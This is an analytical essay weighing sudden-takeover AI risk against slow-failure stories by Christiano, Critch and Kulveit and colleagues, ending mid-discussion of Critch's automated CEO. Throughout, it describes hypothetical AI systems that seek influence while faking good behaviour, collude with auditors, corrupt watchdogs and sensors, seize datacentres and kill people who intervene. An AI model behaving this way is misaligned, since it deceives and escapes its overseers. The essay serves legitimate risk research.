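# Did slow-failure stories broaden or dilute AI alignment priorities?

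## Sudden takeover, slow failure, and what each story asked researchers to do

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Much of it grew out of the worry that humanity could lose control of the future to a sufficiently capable AI, which might kill everyone or leave people alive but powerless. The best-known version is a sudden takeover, in which one AI system, or a coordinated group, quickly gains power that humanity cannot resist. Since 2019, several widely read texts have described slow failure, in which people lose control over months or decades, often to many systems at once, and no single moment marks the loss. Some researchers think these stories exposed a danger that work on individual AI systems had missed. Others reply that the stories redescribe failures that alignment research would prevent anyway, skip the hardest part of the problem, or turn it into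 a matter of ordinary governance.

Most of the argument comes from four texts. The oldest is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) introduced the "production web", a story about automated companies. Shortly afterwards, in April 2021, Christiano published a second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) made the case at the scale of whole economies, states and cultures. The four differ on what causes the disaster, how it ends, and what researchers should do.

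### Intent alignment and takeoff

Much of the dispute depends on a narrow meaning of "alignment". *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano later called this "intent alignment", and some writers call it "single-single alignment" because it concerns one AI and one user. The definition covers the AI's motive but not its competence. In Christiano's example, an AI goes to the shop for apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. An aligned AI can also misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

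Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, because neither "trying" nor "what the operator wants" has a settled meaning for a machine. He kept it narrow because a broader definition would include problems that he thought were much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. Someone who accepts the narrow definition can therefore say, without contradiction, that every AI in the world is aligned and that things are still going badly.

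Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a fast takeoff, in which a small group makes a breakthrough, with a continuous acceleration, and argues that the continuous kind is more likely. Christiano reasons that a slightly worse version of a very capable AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it earlier, and even that version would transform the world. "Slow" is relative here. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Christiano guessed that one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete.

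Slow takeoff is easy to confuse with slow failure, but takeoff speed is how fast AI improves, and slow failure is a way people could lose control. A slow takeoff can end in a sudden takeover, as one half of Christiano's 2019 essay describes. Neither term specifies how many AI systems are involved. Writers call a situation multipolar if it contains many AI systems, firms or states and none dominates the rest.

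### The sudden takeover

The usual version starts inside one laboratory. As Christiano described the view to Filan, without sharing it, AI systems become good at AI research before they are much use for biology or running factories. They build better successors, which do the same for many generations, while the world outside changes little. When the resulting system leaves the lab, it is so far ahead that it can work out how to seize the machinery lying around in, as he put it, the next 45 seconds. People in the field call this "foom".

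Christiano doubted the arithmetic of sudden AI progress. If human effort doubles the productivity of AI systems every year, then when AI matches the human researchers, it adds roughly one more team of the same strength. The next doubling would still take about six months to a year, rather than a week. By then, he argued, AI would be one of the most important industries in the world, and people would have seen impressive systems for a year or more.

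If the danger is a sudden takeover, researchers have a fairly definite job. They need to make the AI system trustworthy, or discover that it isn't, before it is strong enough to act. Kulveit and colleagues say that this scenario and deliberate misuse have motivated most of the existing work on existential risk from AI. By this they mean technical methods that keep AI systems honest or unable to use dangerous capabilities, and governance rules and norms for testing systems for autonomy, misalignment and those capabilities.

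### The whimper and the bang

*What failure looks like* opens with the image of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. Christiano says failure will probably not look like that, and offers two other stories, which he calls "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

Christiano's "whimper" story starts from the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals that they cannot. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was good. Christiano lists other pairs, such as reported crime and actual crime, or wealth on paper and effective control over resources. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it makes people far better at reaching the measurable goal in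 each pair and widens the gap between the two.

Institutions then run on the measurable goals. Companies pursue profit, eventually mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors own more and more on paper, and their advisers persuade them that their money is having an effect. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice these problems and correct the measures. But the world grows too complicated for unaided human reasoning to do this, so they automate the corrections, which are also optimized for something measurable. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Thoughtful people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, because everyone really is getting richer and the changes look a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying.

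Christiano described the same thing to Filan in more everyday terms, comparing it to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never quite get carried out, and who cannot find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible. He expected people in this situation not to push back very hard. If they did, he thought the drift could turn into violent conflict.

The bang comes from influence-seeking, meaning behaviour that expands a system's own power because power serves almost any goal. In the 2019 essay, Christiano argues that training tries out a huge number of policies (ways of behaving) and keeps those that score well. Once policies understand the world, one that wants influence has a reason to score well, since good scores get it deployed. Its results then look the same as those of a policy that simply wants to do the task. Christiano says he does not know how often training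 would produce influence-seekers. They could be common, because many different goals lead to influence-seeking and only a few match what the designers intended. But training modifies policies gradually, so it might settle on one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is clever enough to fake it. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time despite a serious effort to avoid it.

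Influence-seeking behavior would be hard to get rid of. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Any automated watchdog is also a product of machine learning and subject to the same pressure. So for years the influence-seekers are useful and look harmless. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated corporation disappears with the money. If people are good at catching the small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into acting.

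Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, the influence-seekers have more to gain from the aftermath of a collapse than from good behaviour. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, with one failure setting off the next. He also describes a bloodless version, in which generals issue an order and nothing obeys it. A later reviewer identified this half of the essay as the old "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop, but now happening piecemeal across society rather than in a single machine. That seems right, because it keeps most of the sudden-takeover argument and changes the setting.

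Christiano introduces both stories as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", which implies that the remedy is intent alignment. He says that a fast enough takeoff would move his expectations back toward the caricature of sudden takeover, with the same basic problems occurring inside a lab. He also says that none of the concerns are new.

### The production web

In Critch's story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to build management software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and firms that hold back from automating begin to lose to competitors. The most automated companies work in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and general-purpose robotic manufacturing.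 They trade with each other and eventually form a "production web" that can run without input from any outside company. One member develops an engineering version of the software, which can upgrade the management version. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

Oversight fails in several ways. Human-run banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Antitrust policy is little help because it is based on whether consumers are better off, and goods have never been so cheap. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then gradually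 use up or destroy arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate and regulators who demand detailed reports. In the bank version, countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or stop mattering. Both versions end the same way as the original. Critch calls this kind of process a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. An everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different moments, and a person who wanders off soon rejoins, so it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one member out of it. In the production web, competition to produce drives the process by removing whatever is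 slower, which eventually includes people.

These failures all involve many agents, but they don't have to be slow. In a faster version, automated organisations trading in a new digital currency reach almost every major company within five months, and by the second year are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Critch also describes a "flash war", in which two countries' automated attack-detection systems escalate one malfunction into annihilation.

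Critch then proposes two kinds of intervention. The first is to ensure that every agent strongly prefers not to marginalise or exterminate people. The second is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for agents to deal with one another. Critch calls the two complementary and "arguably necessary", but complains that hardly anyone does technical work on the second. Critch sees little overlap between researchers who think technically about extinction from AI and those who think technically about group-level processes. Critch wants the researchers who work on extinction to take up multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies many learning systems in a shared environment. They should also, in Critch's view, treat harmful processes as a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to good outcomes.

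The production web story leaves unclear whether the AI systems running its companies are still trying to do what their owners want. Each company loosely aims at "maximizing production", but its true objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters that somebody tuned for good business results years earlier. If the systems are no longer trying to do what their owners want, the story may be about intent alignment after all.

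### A world that reports no trouble

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written some months before. Outer alignment is about whether the objective that developers use in training rewards what people want. Inner alignment is about whether the trained system ends up pursuing that objective. In this story, inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem. Things go wrong because the systems keep trying to make things look good to human judges, as they were trained to do.

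The story begins with an investment boom. AI systems run factories, direct money, and design drones and other AI systems. Soon nobody can judge a factory plan or an investment by reading it, so people judge by results. In early accidents, a financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city because the enemy has corrupted the communications and everything looks fine from outside. People respond with sensible fixes. They penalise the system when a fraud later comes to light, use the corrected audit, and add more cameras and check them against each other. The fixes work, and the systems learn to avoid anything that would look bad this year or next.

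Meanwhile, people stop being able to understand the systems used for oversight. They could still shut the factories down, but they would become militarily irrelevant unless China did the same. Watchdog systems keep issuing warnings, but people take them less seriously because nobody can tell which are real. After years of drift, the last step is a takeover. Controlling the sensors is easier for the AI systems than keeping the world in good order, so they break into cameras and communications, seize the datacentres, and replace the training data with permanent good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

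Christiano described this as a world where alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society copes more competently than he expected, and the result is worse than he expected, rather than as a forecast. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He had roughly a three-year transition in mind, and thought the story would be much less frightening if the transition took far longer, because people would have time to solve the problem. He told it this way because he was particularly interested in outer alignment. The hard technical question in the story is how people can supervise work they can no longer evaluate. But he also said he had not picked a story in which alignment work done in advance was especially valuable. In this one, a huge amount of alignment work would be under way during the boom itself, much of it done by AI. He thought early work might matter most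 if takeoff were much faster or society's response much worse.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought to function. The paper puts more weight on the second reason, which is hard to see because no one has ever lived without that dependence.

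About 60 per cent of US national income has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP. People can buy things because they can do useful work. If AI does the work instead, workers by default lose that income and, with it, their say over what the economy produces. Governments similarly depend on citizens, who can refuse to pay taxes or to serve as soldiers and officials. "Gradual Disempowerment" likens governments that need their citizens less to "rentier" states, which live on oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. The comparison is fair but limited, because even an oil state needs human police and clerks. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but that limit disappears if AI systems can carry ideas without human help. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an erratic persona that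 emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users spread its outbursts online, the text became part of later training data, and other companies' models could then imitate the persona after a few lines of prompting.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the three systems can't be relied on to keep one another in check, because help from one often just moves the problem. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion in favour of more automation. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, AI operations outbid people for land and energy, and even basic needs become unaffordable. According to the paper,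 this could plausibly end in human extinction.

The paper's best-known claim is that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient", though it does not call them unnecessary. It also uses "alignment" more broadly than Christiano does, for the degree to which any system, including a government, satisfies what people want. An economy can therefore be misaligned in this sense even if no AI in it has disobeyed. The paper says systems can drift out of alignment while each AI successfully follows the "local specification of its goals". But an AI can meet its specification exactly without trying to do what its user wants, so it may still lack intent alignment.

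They group the work they want under four heads:

- measuring the loss of influence, for example through the share of GDP that goes to AI, or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes;
- limiting AI influence through required human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, which they expect to serve mostly as stopgaps;
- strengthening human influence, with faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for people's interests;
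- basic research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep human values and agency in a civilisation made up of people and machines.

They say plainly that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

"Gradual Disempowerment" lists Christiano's 2019 essay and several works by Critch among its predecessors, and one of its authors, David Krueger, had written with Critch before. The paper summarises Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. That summary fits the "whimper" scenario in his essay but fits the "bang" scenario poorly, because there people lose control in what he calls a "rapid phase transition".

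### Three questions under one name

If researchers solved intent alignment completely, so that every AI tried to do what its user wanted, neither of Christiano's two stories would happen, at least as he tells them. Critch would have one of the two interventions he wants but still lack the other. Most of the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain, because well-meaning AI systems could still make people unnecessary. The question of whether slow-failure stories broadened or diluted the field's priorities therefore covers several proposals and at least three separate matters.

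The likelihood of slow failure depends on how fast AI improves, how hard alignment is, and how firmly people would resist losing influence. A vivid story is weak evidence that slow failure is likely. Christiano himself says in the 2019 essay that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

Someone can think slow failure quite likely without thinking it calls for different work. That is close to Christiano's position in 2019, when he expected wide deployment and gradual drift and said they would result from a failure of intent alignment. Critch thinks different work is needed because competition can defeat precautions taken one agent at a time. Kulveit and colleagues reach the same conclusion because institutions may stop needing people even if each AI does as it should.

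Even if the different work is worth doing, it could draw researchers, money and attention away from the technical alignment problem of making a single powerful AI trustworthy. It could equally bring in economists and political scientists who would never have worked on that problem. The four texts are not enough to tell whether either happened, because that depends on what people did after reading them and what they would have done otherwise.

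## The case that slow-failure stories corrected a blind spot

Researchers who think the field had a blind spot mostly accept that alignment research is worth doing, but they disagree with others in the field about where one more researcher would do the most good. Andrew Critch has argued this at length in his posts and in the discussion under the production web story, where Christiano and others questioned him.

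### The next researcher

Critch argues that technology firms worth trillions of dollars already have reason to pay for intent alignment, because a company that uses an AI system wants it to do what the company asks. Far fewer people work on how companies and countries that use AI could bargain with one another and govern themselves jointly. He would therefore send newcomers to this smaller field, since one more person on alignment only speeds up something industry will do anyway. He said he would send them to alignment instead if the biggest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

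Christiano asked why companies would harm their own shareholders if their AI systems were aligned. Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive that at first meets regularly with its board for "alignment check-ins". The meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the board asks for fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will drift further from what the board wants, and the board tells it to carry on anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never manage to agree to stop together. Christiano replied that a system that behaves like this is simply misaligned.

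Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree because tiny shortfalls add up. If a system behaves acceptably 99.99 per cent of the time, the chance that it does so a million times in a row is practically zero. In a survey he published in 2020, he calculated that being 55 per cent sure that a million AI operations will all avoid disaster requires being about 99.99994 per cent sure of each. This calculation treats a single failure as fatal and failures as independent, though copies of one model would probably tend to succeed or fail together. Still, it explains why Critch doubts that a system reliable enough for one customer would be reliable enough for a civilisation.

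David Krueger, who has written with both Critch and Kulveit, describes a related trap in *Sociotechnical AI safety* called the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better one is useful enough to make a lot of money even though nobody can trust it yet. Such a system is partially aligned, meaning that it is useful and mostly obedient but persistently misses some of what people want. Krueger imagines someone making a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is eight thousand expected deaths, and the person who collects the money bears almost none of the risk. If Krueger is right, progress on alignment can make the world more dangerous for a while, because it makes systems profitable to deploy before they can be trusted.

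Critch did not want existing alignment researchers to switch unless the other work naturally interested them. He told Christiano that technology companies still needed people like him. Critch wanted to recruit people who would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable, which would take no one away from alignment. But he also said that "another Paul", a new researcher who cared about existential risk, would do more good on problems with many systems and many stakeholders than on intent alignment. That advice could leave alignment with fewer researchers, since such a person might well have chosen it otherwise.

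### Ten research areas

Critch had already described the research he wanted in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). The survey grew out of a longer report with Krueger on twenty-nine research directions, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley announced in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"* (2020). Critch used "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction, and he wanted to distinguish it from alignment. He said that about half his motivation for writing was the worry that research on one person and one AI would not be enough to achieve existential safety.

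He gave each area marks out of ten, which he called entirely subjective:

| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Many learning systems together | 2 | 4 | 0 |
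| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended harm | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Understanding how a model reasons | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Constraining unfair decisions | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
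| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning is close to the centre of alignment research, and it shares the lowest mark for helpfulness. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers just well enough to sell them things. He called contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful" to existential safety, apart from what researchers learn by making them, because better alignment gets powerful systems into use sooner and leaves less time to negotiate treaties. This is a much stronger claim than that alignment has enough researchers. In 2021 he put it more mildly, saying that for any given deployment date, better alignment is good and complements better cooperation. Whether alignment work helps on balance then depends on how much earlier it makes companies deploy, and Critch gave no estimate of that.

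Critch's marks depend on more than the number of agents. He classed interpretability as work on one person and one AI but gave it 8, because he feared that institutions full of AI would become opaque to one another and so less able to cooperate. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2, because he thought its most likely use was to help companies run fleets of fast-moving machines, which might even learn to cooperate at people's expense. In the later post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he urged people worried about extinction to study this field, but he recommended it as a place to begin thinking and learning, which is consistent with the 6 he had given it for educational value.

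Critch's highest ratings depend on what he calls "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure on AI to produce or avoid certain effects on society. Lawmakers are reluctant to require something that looks technically impossible, and a company can more easily call a demand unreasonable if the necessary algorithms are ten years away than if they are one year away. Computer scientists can therefore make a rule politically possible by publishing honest partial solutions before anyone asks for them. Critch compared AI laboratories with drug companies, which need certification to make synthetic viruses and must then follow safety protocols and admit outside auditors. He pointed out that almost no such requirements applied to private AI labs in 2020.

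Critch expected computational social choice to matter later, once companies were selling aligned AI widely and society had become too fast and complicated for people to follow. Algorithms would then have to hold other algorithms to account. He called it "a terrible idea" to leave the design of such algorithms to future AI systems, because people would lose the ability to check whether the answers were reasonable.

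One reader who tried the same exercise gave preference learning 8 and computational social choice 3, nearly the reverse of Critch's scores. Critch's record lends his judgement some support. He says he concluded in 2011 that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research, and that by 2020 he had the same feeling about the problems that come after alignment. But one correct prediction is weak evidence of good judgement, and someone who made the same prediction could still rank the ten areas differently.

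The blind spot he described in 2021 was also fairly narrow. He credited the blogger Scott Alexander with the 2016 idea of an "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without people. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had written about "structural risk", which comes from the relationships between agents rather than from any one of them. He complained about the lack of technical work, but acknowledged that researchers in the humanities and social sciences had already taken up the idea. So the production web made an existing worry vivid to technical researchers rather than revealing a new danger.

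### Critch's probabilities in 2021 and 2024

In the 2021 discussion, Critch gave at least a 10 per cent chance to a fatal race to the bottom this century and at most about 3 per cent to a unipolar "world takeover". In the race to the bottom, two or more cultures each keep loosening control over their technology, and its economic activity becomes less and less safe for people, until humanity goes extinct without having chosen to. The two figures don't add up to a total risk from AI, because other disasters could fall outside both. He said both estimates had fallen considerably over about three years, as computer scientists became more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments pressed for regulation.

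By October 2024, Critch was far more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), he gave a 35 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first few AGI systems and die out as a result. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) He gave a further 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth after AGI arrives and then die out through pollution, resource depletion or war. He confirmed in comments on the essay that the two do not overlap, so together they make an 85 per cent chance of extinction over about 25 years.

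Critch's estimate of the early danger rose most, from no more than 3 per cent to 35 per cent. The later category is broader, since it covers losing control of one of several early systems and not only a unipolar takeover, but the wording alone can hardly explain such a large increase. He still thought the slow route more likely, by a ratio of about 1.4 to 1, down from at least 3 to 1. He called early loss of control much more imminent than when he began working on it in 2012, and also much less neglected. He therefore kept his argument about neglect, but now applied it to what happens to human industries once AGI exists.

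His account of the cause also changed. In his 2021 account, nobody wanted the race to end in extinction, but in 2024 he blamed "successionism", the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. He expected between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans, and to gain power from it until AI replaced them too. He guessed that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel this way. He based that guess on an informal sample, his conversations with hundreds of colleagues.

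This version answers the objection that intent alignment would prevent the disaster, because the AI systems can obey their users perfectly. But it is also closer to deliberate misuse, and it needs an explanation of why everyone else would let it happen. One reader pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. This reader thought they might lack agreement that extinction is coming and on which policies would stop it, and that AI could help with both.

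Critch's remedy moved from computer science to business. He wanted to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, so that powerful commercial interests would have a stake in keeping humans alive. He had co-founded a healthcare company, though he still spent a day or more each week on the control problem. A commenter asked how people could keep regulators on their side with no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they could not, so they must keep some of that power. Another reader objected that he had never made a full case for the plan, and doubted that the essay had persuaded anyone to work on it for the right reasons. The objection seems fair, because Critch explains why he wants these industries to last much better than he explains how they would beat competitors that don't need people.

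Critch continued to distrust purely technical remedies. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he argued that no technical field, including alignment and safety, is certain to help humanity. He asked researchers to work out who would use their results and for what.

### Why people change the subject

After discussing the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* for about a year and a half, its first author, Jan Kulveit, described how people tend to avoid it. He meant thoughtful researchers, rather than people who doubt that AI will become capable, and said they could discuss other routes to extinction quite well but stopped engaging when they came to this one.

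Kulveit describes a "shell game" in which people answer worries about the economy by pointing to the state, worries about the state by pointing to democratic culture, and worries about culture by pointing back to the economy. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but each relies on another system that still needs people. He noticed this most among specialists in a single field, whose tools assume that the rest of society keeps working.

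Kulveit also describes a "flinch" away from the argument. Some researchers accept what it says about wages but ignore what it implies for governments, and would rather discuss whether machines will ever outdo humans at massage. Others decide that it is just the familiar multipolar scenario or Christiano's influence-seeking story. Alignment researchers often say that aligned AI will solve the problem later, and that without aligned AI everyone is doomed anyway. Kulveit replies that a large company or a government will probably have built such an AI, after years in which weaker AI changed what that institution needed from people. The AI is therefore unlikely to be one person's faithful assistant.

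Incentives also contributed to the blind spot. The leading laboratories began from worries about powerful AI and its technical risks, and their plans for success rely on their influence over the technology. Kulveit observes that *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is detailed about curing diseases but vague about how the economy would then work. Careers and grants in AI safety also follow established topics. Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously.

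None of this shows that the people Kulveit describes are wrong. Incentives can lead someone to a true belief, and people who propose a new theory have a career interest in it too. If someone says the state will redistribute income, the way to answer them is to show that the state would fail to do so. Kulveit does make an argument of that kind, which is that all three systems depend on human work and so may weaken at the same time. A critic could defeat it by finding one institution that would go on serving people without needing them, and psychology doesn't help to settle whether one exists. Kulveit concedes some of this. He allows that better thinking by AI might solve the problem, says he means no criticism of individual researchers, and ends by admitting that he does not know what is going on.

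A little evidence supports Kulveit's account. A technical alignment researcher replied that he found these ideas important and hard to refute, had no idea what to do about them, and noticed an urge to dismiss them so that he could carry on with his own work. He still thought he should carry on, because that work was going well. His reply also suggests a less psychological explanation, which is that people work on problems where they can see a next step. Kulveit and his co-authors themselves say that nobody has a plausible plan for this one.

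The claim about academic incentives has at least one exception. The 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, published a version of the paper as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), so machine-learning researchers could evidently get the argument into print. This is weaker evidence about economists, who were Kulveit's main example.

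### Accumulated harm and the second phase

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh traces the blind spot to the definition of catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, an influential writer on existential risk, who treats a catastrophe as one decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad overall. The usual picture of AI risk follows this pattern, and Kasirzadeh calls it the decisive hypothesis. Alongside it, Kasirzadeh proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller AI harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. None of these harms looks existential at the time, and people usually classify them as ethical or social risks.

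The distinction may give people who study the social harms of AI a place in the debate about extinction. The accumulative hypothesis covers more causes than Kulveit's argument, which has one main driver, the declining need for human work and thought. But the contrast with Ord may be smaller than it looks. A threshold is also a decisive point, even if nobody notices passing it, so the two hypotheses differ mostly in what causes the disaster and whether anyone could see it coming. The accumulative hypothesis is also hard to test until somebody can say roughly where the threshold lies.

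Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, enthusiastically endorsed *Gradual Disempowerment* and divided the problem into two phases. In "Phase 1", people must solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. If they succeed, they reach "Phase 2", where they must stay in control of a world in which AI is better than they are at nearly everything. Mowshowitz thinks gradual disempowerment is the default outcome of Phase 2. He considers technical alignment necessary but not enough, and treats sudden takeover as a separate danger that could come first.

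Mowshowitz thought the paper understated its case. Governments today must take account of people's ability to rebel, which he expected to fade. He also thought the paper should have stated the assumption that owners will stop directing their AI systems, because those who stay involved will lose to those who don't. He had little faith in the proposed remedies, since a human overseer who cannot follow a decision, and who risks being replaced for slowing it down, is a weak safeguard. And he asked how countries that cannot agree to pause AI development would agree to limit AI's use, which he considered much harder.

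Others on this side take both dangers seriously. Kulveit calls the risk from sudden jumps in capability "real and unacceptably high", and says his argument matters most if no rapid loss of control happens first. David Duvenaud, a co-author who once led a team at Anthropic, repeated the paper's argument to Robert Wiblin (2025) and gave a 70 to 80 per cent chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. Another co-author, writing in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), described a fast route to extinction and a gradual one, and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, which would address both.

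In Mowshowitz's two-phase account, the benefit of removing either danger depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to both. If *p* is the chance of disaster in Phase 1, and *q* is the chance of disaster in Phase 2 for a world that gets that far, the chance of surviving both is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Critch's 2024 figures make *p* 35 per cent and *q* about 77 per cent, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of survival. Removing the early danger would raise that only to 23 per cent, because most of the worlds saved in Phase 1 would be lost in Phase 2. Removing the gradual danger would raise it to 65 per cent. But someone who puts *p* at 90 per cent and *q* at 50 per cent starts with a 5 per cent chance of survival, which rises to 50 per cent if the early danger is removed and only 10 per cent if the gradual one is. The calculation leaves out how far one more researcher could reduce either danger,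 which was the question Critch began with.

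## The reply that these failures are alignment failures

Critch posted the production web story on 31 March 2021, and several alignment researchers argued with him in the comments. They agreed that the ending would be terrible, but doubted that the AI systems in the story could be doing what their owners wanted, since the owners lose everything and then die. If the systems had stopped serving their owners, the disaster is a failure of intent alignment, and it would be odd to conclude from it that researchers should work on something else.

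Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, made the objection most plainly. She said the management software and automated organisations in the story were each misaligned with their own user, which is the ordinary kind of misalignment. She could see three reasons why a world with many AI systems might need extra technical research. Systems that serve different people might ruin something all of those people depend on, as fishing fleets do when they empty a shared sea. An aligned AI might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so it would need to be safe without losing much performance. An AI with several users would also need some way to balance what they want. But Critch's stories did not seem to her to be about any of these problems.

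Critch answered that he had the shared-sea problem in mind. He said he was asking for more attention to existing fields such as multi-agent reinforcement learning and computational social choice, not for a new kind of alignment research. He then challenged Kosoy to point to one decision by one system that showed the system was badly misaligned with its user. The challenge was reasonable because the story describes trends and almost never shows a machine making a choice. Christiano approached the same problem by asking what a loyal machine would have done at each stage.

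### What a loyal company would do

If every AI manager in a company wants to benefit its shareholders, the company will still automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as much as it can, because doing so makes the shareholders richer. Up to this point it looks the same as a member of the production web, but the two should differ in what happens to the proceeds. Christiano argued that competition explains why companies produce and invest so much, but not why the owners stop receiving anything.

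Christiano made this point most forcefully about the ending, in which people run out of water and breathable air while the machines go on building factories and supplying them with electricity. He argued that if the machines can secure electricity for the factories and care about their owners, they should put at least as much effort into securing air for the owners. He also asked why an aligned chief executive would not tell its board long before then where things were heading. Such a machine would also consider the outcome a catastrophe, so it would have good reason to ask humans for help.

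Christiano could think of two explanations. Perhaps the chief executives were no longer aligned, or had handed over to successors that weren't, in which case Kosoy was right. Or perhaps they still wanted to help people but would lose to competitors if they did. In that case, Critch needed to explain what the trade-off was, and why a company could not gather resources as fast as its rivals while still letting shareholders decide how to use them.

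One commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, trapping customers who also own its shares, or destroying a competitor in which its shareholders have invested. Software that maximises the share price may therefore be bad for everyone who owns the shares. This is a gap in intent alignment, which assumes that somebody's wishes count as the ones to follow. If the user is "the company", an AI could be aligned with its user and still harm every person involved. But Christiano was talking about the shareholders themselves, and he took profit to mean real resources that reach them, a standard the companies in the story fail completely.

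Critch thought that people were already on a slippery slope, and that many felt used by their employers in ways that had little to do with what they value. Christiano replied that this was a common and important complaint about who benefits from the economy, but that it did not show that companies fail the people they are supposed to serve. He thought most production did end up as things people want.

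### The chief executive and its board

Critch mainly answered these questions with the example of the automated chief executive whose board gives up its "alignment check-ins" to keep pace with other companies. Critch called such a system highly but not perfectly aligned, because it keeps the board content with each decision given what competitors are doing.

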